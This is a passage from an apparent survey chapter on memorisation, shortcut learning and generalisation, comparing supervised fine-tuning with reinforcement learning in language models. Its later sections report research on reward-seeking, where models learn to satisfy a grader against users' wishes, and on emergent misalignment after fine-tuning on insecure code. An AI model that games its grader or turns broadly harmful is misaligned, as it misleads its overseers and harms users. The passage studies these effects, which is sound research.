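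With ordinary training, a network got every training picture right and 97.3% of new pictures from the same mix. But on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, it got only 60.0% of new pictures right. When the researchers stopped training early, accuracy on the worst combination was 7.1% for training pictures and 6.7% for new ones. The network apparently first learned to go by the background and later fitted the exceptions. Fitting them helped with some new pictures, as Feldman's theory would predict, but it also made the training score perfect, so the shortcut no longer showed there.

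### Ignoring the better feature

A model trained on Waterbirds might rely on the background because it is simple or because it predicts the label so well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) separated these possibilities in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one of their datasets, each picture had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label.

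Four types of image network learned the task perfectly. To find out whether they relied on the digit half or the photograph half of each picture, the researchers shuffled one half among the test pictures so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, while shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. The networks had made no use of the photographs, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

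A version with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other, so a classifier needs two thresholds to use it. At the start of training, every example pushes the weight on the first number in the same direction. A small weight on the second number helps with half of one class and hurts with the other half, so the pushes on it largely cancel. Once the network uses the first number to classify every example by a wide enough margin, the hinge loss is zero and provides no gradient for learning the second. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer.

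Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable. In 10% of examples it carried no information about the label, so it could predict at most 95% of labels, while each of the complex features could predict all of them. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100% on new examples. Networks trained on all the features scored about 95%, and the researchers found that these networks still used only the simple one. No combination of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay that they tried fixed this.

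These networks reached training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the simple feature alone allows. They must have memorised most of the exceptions, even though a better rule would have covered them all. In the arithmetic experiments, networks that had memorised their training answers often learned the right rule later, but here the wrong rule had already removed most of the error.

### How many examples the right rule needs

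Marty and colleagues explain the choice between features with the two-part code. If $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe model $p$, and $\Delta(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that it wastes compared with the best possible predictor, then the best model for $N$ examples is the one with the smallest

$$L(p) + N\,\Delta(p)$$

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. Suppose that three models compete to classify birds, with these invented costs:

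- The *shortcut* uses the background. It takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per label.
- The *robust rule* uses the bird's shape. It takes 500 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per label, because some birds are hard to make out.
- The *source model* also works out which nature reserve a picture comes from, and uses what it has learned about the birds and backgrounds there. It takes 3,000 bits and wastes nothing.

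| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 525 | 3,000 |
| 1,800 | 590 | 590 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,050 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,050 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,050 | 10,500 | 3,000 |

The robust rule has the lowest total only between 1,800 and 50,000 examples. Each limit is the point where two solutions have equal totals, like the critical dataset size in grokking. Below 1,800, the shortcut makes too few mistakes to justify the extra 450 bits needed to describe the robust rule. Collecting more data helps here because the shortcut's mistakes add up.

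Above 50,000 examples, more data has the opposite effect. The source model saves only 0.05 bits per label, but with enough labels the total saving exceeds its extra 2,500 bits. It is the better model for the reserves in the training data, so an ordinary test set would show an improvement. But on pictures from a new reserve, what it has learned about the old ones is useless or misleading.

The limits depend on the data as well as the models. If more varied backgrounds raised the shortcut's waste to 0.55 bits per label, the robust rule would start to have the lowest total at 900 examples instead of 1,800. If the reserves were so easy to recognise that the source model took fewer than 590 bits, the robust rule would never have the lowest total.

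The formula may also explain why Shah's networks relied on a worse feature. Their unreliable feature leaves 10% of labels completely unknown, which adds an average of 0.1 bits per label. Suppose a network needs 10,000 examples to learn a complex feature and guesses until then. Under prequential coding, those guesses add about 10,000 bits, so using the complex feature saves bits only after about 100,000 examples. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the complex feature when no other is available, but much too small for that feature to give the shorter code. In the pictures that combine digits and photographs, both halves predict the label perfectly, so the photographs would never give the shorter code, however large the training set.

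### Testing the range with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their account on the task of judging whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. The pictures came from two artificial sources. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the pictures came from one source, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. As predicted, networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on shape.

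In the second experiment, the sources were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using only shape could reach at most 85% accuracy. The colours followed the flipped labels, so a network that knew the source could get every answer right from the colour. The only clue to the source was a watermark in the right-hand column of pixels, drawn from 50 random patterns for each source. No rule connected a pattern to its source, so a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use the watermarks. The networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes, and less at larger sizes as they switched to the watermarks.

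Marty and colleagues repeated the experiments, varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. More watermarks delayed the switch away from shape, as the formula predicts. Across all versions, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch correlated at 0.976.

This strongly supports the formula, but in a narrow setting. The networks were all small, with two hidden layers, and they learned one artificial task whose features were easy to separate. The theory assumes that a model uses one type of feature at a time and switches abruptly, but the real networks changed gradually and used a mixture near the switch. The researchers also measured each feature's complexity by how quickly the same kind of network learned it, so the result doesn't give an independent measure of simplicity.

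More data may also fail to help if training is too short. Paren combined five simple features, each right 60% of the time, with a parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, plain networks and Transformers fitted nearly all their training data but usually failed to use the parity when it was hidden among 10 or more bits. When every training step used new examples, the plain networks improved, as the formula suggests, but the Transformers often got worse.

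*When More is Less (2023)* gives a more realistic example of harm from extra data. Adding training data from a second hospital lowered performance on the group of patients the models did worst on in 43% of cases, even though the models were then tested on data from that hospital. The paper attributes the harm to new misleading correlations. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one way this can happen. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so a pneumonia detector relied on marks in the X-rays that identified the hospital. But adding a second hospital changes the mix of data as well as the amount, so this result does not directly test the upper limit in Marty and colleagues' theory.

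### Tasks that need a weaker bias

A strong preference for simple functions can do harm when the right function is complex, even without a shortcut. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such tasks by changing the activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output. They replaced standard functions such as ReLU with one drawn through about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained a network from new random weights and moved the points to reduce its error on held-out examples. They measured the trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

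The results depended on the task:

| Task | Effect of the tuned activation function |
|---|---|
| Classifying images | Little gain; one common result was a smooth version of ReLU that engineers already use |
| Predicting an image's class as a number | Clear gain, with more complex functions |
| Classifying rows of a table (16 datasets) | Closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees |
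| Modular addition | About ten times faster, with almost no delay before generalisation |

Predictions from tabular data often require complex functions because a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output. Sales might change abruptly between Saturday and Sunday, for example, whereas two photographs with almost the same pixels usually have the same label. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLU networks did quite well on some.

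The modular arithmetic result suggests that grokking is slow partly because the network's bias doesn't suit the task. But some networks with tuned functions later lost test accuracy, and Teney and colleagues don't know why. Their method also searched for better generalisation rather than for complexity. On one image dataset, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy, so the tuned functions must have changed something besides complexity.

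They also tested a ten-class version of Shah's pictures. With ReLU, the networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. A tuned activation function made them rely more on the photographs, but with enough training they again relied mainly on the digits. Tuning also required validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers had to know what the shortcut was.

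Weakening the bias doesn't reliably help on new kinds of data either. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. They measured simplicity as sensitivity to gradual changes across an image relative to sensitivity to fine detail. Models with a stronger bias did better on new kinds of data, while those with a weaker bias better resisted images altered to fool them. On textures, though, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks rely on a few gradual patterns even when fine ones predict better. Whether a stronger bias helps seems to depend on which features stay reliable when the data change.

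### Training against a known shortcut

When engineers know the shortcut, they can change the objective so that it no longer pays. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) sorts the training examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. A network that goes by the background does badly on waterbirds on land, so it scores badly on this objective however rare those pictures are.

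Group DRO works poorly if the network can memorise the rare groups. Once the network fits every training picture, the loss is near zero in all groups, and the new objective has almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with much stronger weight decay or with early stopping. The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

| Settings | Objective | New pictures, average | Training pictures, worst group | New pictures, worst group |
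|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight decay | Average loss | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Strong weight decay | Group DRO | 96.6 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 93.2 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

With the ordinary objective, regularisation greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group, because it stopped the network from memorising exceptions and left it with the shortcut. With group DRO, the same regularisation left a rule that worked for all the groups. In one task, the network had to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities, and blond men were rare. Group DRO made no difference there with standard settings, but with early stopping it raised accuracy on the worst group to 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary objective. Reducing memorisation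 therefore helps only if the objective also favours the right rule.

Balancing the data so that the shortcut is right only as often as chance can backfire. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small Transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a network as successful if, at any point in training, it got every example right on a test set where the shortcut was always wrong.

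| Training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 networks | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Chou and Hoang's explanation is that a network quickly learns the shortcut, after which the examples that fit it have almost no loss and stop affecting training. The 10% that don't fit then dominate the updates and push the network towards the true rule, provided it is large enough to learn it. The measured updates are consistent with this, but Chou and Hoang didn't test the explanation by altering the updates. Parity may also be a special case, because balanced data gives a network no partly correct rule to learn first, whereas the shortcut, the largest number's parity, is one ingredient of the answer. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger networks succeeded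 at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later returned to the shortcut.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

Some methods are meant to make networks learn more features without specifying which ones matter. Combining several networks trained from different random weights isn't enough, since Shah and colleagues found that they all relied on the same simple feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks (2026)* reports that networks trained with Muon on Shah's pictures still ignored the photographs, even though Muon makes networks learn strong and weak patterns at more equal speeds.

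The same work trained a series of networks, blocking each from using the main directions in the weights of earlier ones. The early networks used only the digits. Later networks had no useful patterns left in the digits and relied more on the photographs, until swapping a photograph for one from the other class caused errors in more than 60% of cases. These later networks were less accurate overall because the photographs are harder to classify.

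This method gave almost no benefit on larger image networks, apparently because those networks could store the same features in different directions. A penalty on similarity between the networks' internal signals worked better. The researchers trained ten networks on ImageNet and used their combined features to classify CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The penalty raised accuracy from 29.8% to 35.7%. In language models, the penalty made the internal signals different, but the models' predictions stayed much the same and didn't improve on a new kind of text.

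Another method, *deep feature reweighting*, needs less computation because it keeps a trained network's features and retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of examples. It assumes that the network has learned the right feature but gives it too little weight. That may not hold if the network was trained on data with an extreme shortcut. On Shah's pictures, a simple classifier that read the middle layers of five early networks from the series told cars from trucks only 65.1% of the time.

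Delzer and Bender compared several remedies in a deliberately hard setting. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version, the shortcut was right 98% of the time, which left each of the two rare groups with 8 training images and 2 validation images. With only two validation images, measured accuracy for a rare group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is hard to choose settings or tell whether a remedy has worked. Most of the remedies also needed group labels, and an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly when they were this small.

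The most consistent method was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which doesn't need group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher decides whether the correct label has changed too. If the prediction changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark got darker, the teacher keeps the old label and the altered image is added to the training set. This creates examples of the rare groups even when the original data have none. The teacher can be a human expert or a model without the bias, but it has to be able to label the altered images correctly.

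Gains elsewhere have been modest, and some disappear when the data change again. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging (2026)*, remedies improved results by 1 to 3 percentage points on data like the training set, and by about 3% to 10% on a digit test where the shortcut was reversed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets (2025)* changed the mix of examples within the rare groups, for instance by using different bird species. One method that did very well on the original data then lost about 35% of its accuracy on the worst group.

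## Does fine-tuning on examples memorise while reinforcement learning finds rules?

After a language model learns to predict ordinary text, its developers usually train it further for particular tasks. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains it to reproduce given answers, while *reinforcement learning* (RL) trains it on scores for its own attempts. An influential paper from 2025 concluded that SFT memorises and RL generalises. Later experiments suggest that most of the difference comes from the training data. RL can also strengthen a different rule from the one the developers wanted.

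### One hand of cards, two objectives

SFT uses the cross-entropy loss, added up over the tokens of a given answer. In RL, the model writes its own answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a program or another model gives it a reward $r(x, y)$. Training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is an optional penalty that grows as the answers of the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, differ more from those of the starting model, $\pi_0$.

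In one card game, the player has to make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. In this example, the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, and the prompt states that kings count as 10. The given answer is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1. The rewards in the table come from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the source of the slogan.

| Answer | Effect of SFT | Reward in RL |
|---|---|---|
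| 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 (given answer) | Raises its probability | 5 |
| 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 (also 24) | None directly | 5 |
| (1 + 6) × 3 + 10 (makes 31) | None directly | −1 |
| (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 (counts the king as 13) | None directly | −2 |
| A broken formula | None directly | −3 |

Suppose the model writes the given answer 20% of the time, the other correct answer 60% of the time and the third answer the remaining 20%. The SFT loss is 1.61 and the average reward is 3.8. If the first two probabilities swap, the loss falls to 0.51, but the reward stays at 3.8. SFT therefore keeps pushing the model towards one wording, while RL rewards both correct answers equally.

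RL also depends much more on what the model can already do. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$, and the reward is 5 for that answer and −1 for anything else. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the correct answer is $1-p$ under SFT and $6p(1-p)$ under RL without the penalty. At $p = 0.001$, these are 0.999 and 0.006, so a model that almost never succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from under RL. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT and applied RL directly to their base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured responses that the scoring program couldn't use.

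The optional penalty makes the starting model act as a prior. For a fixed prompt, the best possible distribution of answers is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An answer that starts at 1% probability and earns 6 more reward than the alternatives ends at 80% when $\beta = 1$, but only 7% when $\beta = 3$. This trade-off between reward and starting probability has the same form as the Bayesian reading of description length, except that an answer is "simple" if the starting model already gives it a high probability.

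### The experiment behind the slogan

Chu and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that reads text and images. They gave it some SFT, then continued from the same point with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets, using compass directions such as "north" in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests changed only the pictures. The table gives scores in per cent.

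| Change in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Face-card values, cards as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Left and right, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Left and right, streets as pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Cities worldwide instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

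RL raised every score and SFT lowered every score, but the size of the change varied widely. After RL, the model still failed on 85% of hands with the new card values, so it had not mastered the general rule. The last row covers only 18 routes. The model completed 3 of them at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL.

It is also unclear how RL could have taught the model to follow a changed rule, because every training prompt stated that face cards count as 10. A model that always counts a king as 10 gets the same reward and SFT loss as one that reads the king's value from the prompt. More probably, the starting model could already follow instructions to some extent, and RL improved its play without damaging that ability. Chu and colleagues also found that RL could not restore accuracy under the new navigation rule after heavy SFT had reduced it to below 1%, which fits this explanation.

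Chu and colleagues argue that SFT itself is the problem. They added failed attempts and the scoring program's feedback to the SFT data, and performance under the new card values still fell. But the added examples all stated the same card values as before, so the test lacked the variety that would have made the rule in the prompt useful to the model.

### Varying the instructions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) added that variety. The researchers used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first reproduced the failure. After SFT, Llama 3.1 8B solved 92% of the Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands, but none when the prompt renamed "up", "down", "left" and "right".

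To find out what had gone wrong, they built a "fake" test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. Llama scored 90%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. This is a shortcut, like relying on the backgrounds in Waterbirds, except that this one was right in every training example.

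Giving the four moves new random names in each training example fixed the problem without changing the training objective. Llama's score with unfamiliar names rose from 0% to between 85% and 91%, and its score on the fake test fell to 0%.

The card game was harder to fix. The table shows Llama's percentage success rates. A *chain of thought* is a written series of steps leading to the final answer.

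| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on chains of thought | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT on chains of thought, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL after a little SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varying the rules worked when face cards counted as 5, but barely helped with the values that Chu and colleagues tested. Those values also require arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. Most of the improvement on them came from chains of thought, so the fixed prompt explains only part of the original failure. SFT with chains of thought did better than RL under every new card rule, though RL did better with five cards.

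This comparison favours SFT in one respect, because the chains of thought used for SFT were correct attempts by a model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the same task with RL. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on the tests in the table, so the scores probably overstate how well the method would handle new kinds of change.

Penalising changes from the starting model's parameters or output probabilities during SFT also helped with changed instructions, but less than varying the prompts did, and it could slightly reduce performance on the original task. RL had no such penalty in these experiments, so an explicit penalty can't be why it generalised.

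### Training for longer on written reasoning

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues studied when SFT on one subject improves a model's performance in others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, with long chains of thought written by a larger model. After one pass over the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but little in some other subjects, and it had become worse at following instructions. Results like these are the usual evidence that SFT doesn't generalise.

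Over eight passes of SFT, several scores outside mathematics fell at first and then rose above their starting levels. Accuracy rose from 37.5% before fine-tuning to 55.1% on coding problems, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Early in training, the model's responses became very long, often because it repeatedly tried unproductive approaches, and they shortened as accuracy recovered. If training had stopped during the dip, SFT would have appeared only to harm other skills.

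Repetition, which usually encourages memorisation, helped here. With the number of training steps fixed, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on the science questions, while one trained for a single pass over 20,000 examples scored 46.8%. Clear signs of overfitting appeared mainly with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never fell.

The content of the examples mattered less than whether they included reasoning. Chains of thought from a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, whereas varied mathematics problems with the reasoning removed raised it only to 48.3%. The model must have learned general habits from the game, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. Smaller models trained on the same reasoning tended to copy its length without gaining the benefit. The habits also had a drawback, because the trained models became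 more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after justifying this in their reasoning.

Ren and colleagues did not compare these models with RL-trained ones in those experiments, so their results show that SFT can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as RL. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, reports wide agreement that chains of thought help but disagreement about how long they should be. Some studies find that longer chains are better, and another finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length.

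### Giving both methods the same attempts

RL usually trains on more text than SFT. It may use eight attempts at each question, while SFT uses one answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve sets of questions about other subjects. The answers for SFT came from either a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B.

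| Training | Source of the answers | Average score on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | Own attempts | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question | Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question | RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, as many attempts as RL | Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, as many attempts as RL | RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, as many attempts as RL | 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |

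When Hou and colleagues matched only the number of correct attempts, about 39,600, SFT scored slightly below RL. To close the gap, they also had to include some 98,600 attempts with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of these contain useful intermediate steps. The best mixture beat RL by 0.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and they trained each model only once. The result is therefore good evidence that the two perform about equally, but weak evidence that the mixture is better than RL. With a second base model, the best mixture and RL were again almost equal, at 42.6 and 42.5.

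Repeating a smaller set of attempts for the same number of steps worked less well, so more training steps don't explain the improvement. Larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often in other subjects. Removing attempts that used rare methods reduced the model's correct uses of those methods on one test from 108 to 40. This resembles Feldman's long tail, but here the model stores a method it can reuse on different questions.

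Part of the original gap may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. Two closely related multiple-choice tests account for about 70% of the difference between RL and SFT with one answer per question. On one of them, most questions have ten options, so guessing should score about 10%, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. A score that far below guessing suggests the model often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read.

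### How much is due to the objective?

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that SFT inherently memorises. With the loss unchanged, SFT went from failing to performing close to RL when the prompts, the reasoning or the number of attempts changed. Most of the gap that Chu and colleagues found probably came from training data in which one rule never changed and the answers showed no reasoning.

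But in Hou and colleagues' two best SFT datasets, at least 90% of the attempts came from an RL-trained model. When the same number of attempts came from Qwen3-14B instead, SFT scored seven points below RL. SFT can teach a general method from examples that RL produces by trying many answers and keeping what works, so the training objective matters indirectly, through the data it generates.

Fine-tuning on written solutions also gives a model more to memorise than RL does. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so eight attempts at a question carry at most eight bits about its answer. If we assume 0.3 bits per token, a written solution of 1,000 tokens carries 300 bits, many of them about wording. RL could still reward memorised final answers after enough passes over the same questions, but it does much less to make the model memorise the wording of a solution.

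Training a model on its own attempts may also help it keep older skills. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* compares fine-tuning on examples with RL over a series of tasks and finds less forgetting with RL. Keeping an old skill and discovering a rule can look the same on a test with changed instructions, and the slogan that fine-tuning memorises while RL finds rules doesn't distinguish between them.

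### Which behaviour RL strengthens

If RL mostly strengthens what a model already does, it should be possible to predict the result from the starting model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this with an equation from population genetics. Let $L$ be the log-odds that the model shows some behaviour, and let $g$ be the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of attempts. In its simplest form, an equation of this kind is

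$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, g$$

where $t$ counts training batches and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. Behaviours with a positive $g$ spread, those with a negative $g$ die out, and those with $g$ near zero stay as common as they were. Reading the rule in Chu and colleagues' prompts falls into the last group, since it made no difference to the reward.

Suppose one behaviour starts at 10%, another starts at 0.1%, and both gain 0.01 in log-odds per batch. The first reaches 50% after about 220 batches and the second after about 690. If the rarer behaviour had four times the advantage, it would reach 50% first, after about 170 batches. A strategy's starting frequency plays a role similar to simplicity in the earlier accounts, because it determines how much advantage the strategy needs. For Beam, measurements from before RL were enough to predict whether several kinds of misbehaviour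 would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

RL may also tend towards simple strategies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to RL and predicts that training moves from simple strategies that miss much of the reward to complex ones that miss little. Agents in a small grid world followed this pattern, and their reward improved suddenly as their local learning coefficient rose.

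### Learning to please the grader

A model can earn a high reward by doing the task or by working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Researchers call the second strategy *reward-seeking*. If the grader is accurate, both strategies give the same answers in training. The answers differ when the grader makes mistakes or when what it rewards conflicts with what users want.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for such competitions in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, including reward-seeking.

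A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each environment has its own trick, and a general strategy works equally well everywhere but starts out 10,000 times less likely than any trick. Over all of training, the general strategy gains 12 in log-odds. With $E$ environments, each trick gets only $1/E$ of the training, so it gains $12/E$.

| Environments | Share of the general strategy against a trick |
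|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 20 | 90% |

This is the same effect as in the linear model with 100 examples, where the shared weight learned faster because every example updated it. Training on varied tasks also helped models that learn from their prompt acquire a general method. Here, though, "do what the user asked" and "do what the grader rewards" are both general strategies, so variety favours both over narrow tricks and doesn't by itself decide between them. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model of the same question, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. How rare reward-seeking is in a real model before RL therefore matters, but we can't get that number from the toy model.

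In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested directly for reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training, and trained each on invented documents stating that its grader preferred one thing and that another authority, such as its users or developers, preferred the opposite. Since every version learned about the conflict in the same way, differences in their choices should reflect their earlier RL. Later versions more often chose what the documents said the grader preferred.

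The result comes from a single run and may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, so it could have missed a weak effect, or Olmo's RL may not have favoured reward-seeking.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

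SFT can also teach a broader rule than intended. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. The training examples fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "be harmful", and it would have been safer for the model to memorise the narrow behaviour.

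A model may learn the broad rule because it is easier to reach from the starting model. A model trained on internet text already represents harmful behaviour in general, so a small change can produce it, while restricting it to one subject needs an extra condition. In support of this, Soligo and colleagues found the broad solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a training schedule that would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. Any of these schedules might move training towards a different minimum. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also behaved better on general questions. The largest difference in behaviour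 was small and shrank as they added test questions, as random variation would. In most of their wider comparisons, a lower training loss went with more harmful behaviour.

The search doesn't rule out a narrow solution. It covered one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have ended at the same minimum. Every schedule also used the same examples, none of which penalised harmful answers on other subjects. A new schedule can change only the path training takes, but adding good advice on those subjects would make the broad rule fit the data worse.

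Some of the harm may come from something other than a rule in the examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made the models more harmful, but even the most popular answers had some effect. Apparently, fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken earlier safety training. The harm also varied between questions, and the model's internal signals for a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of that variation.
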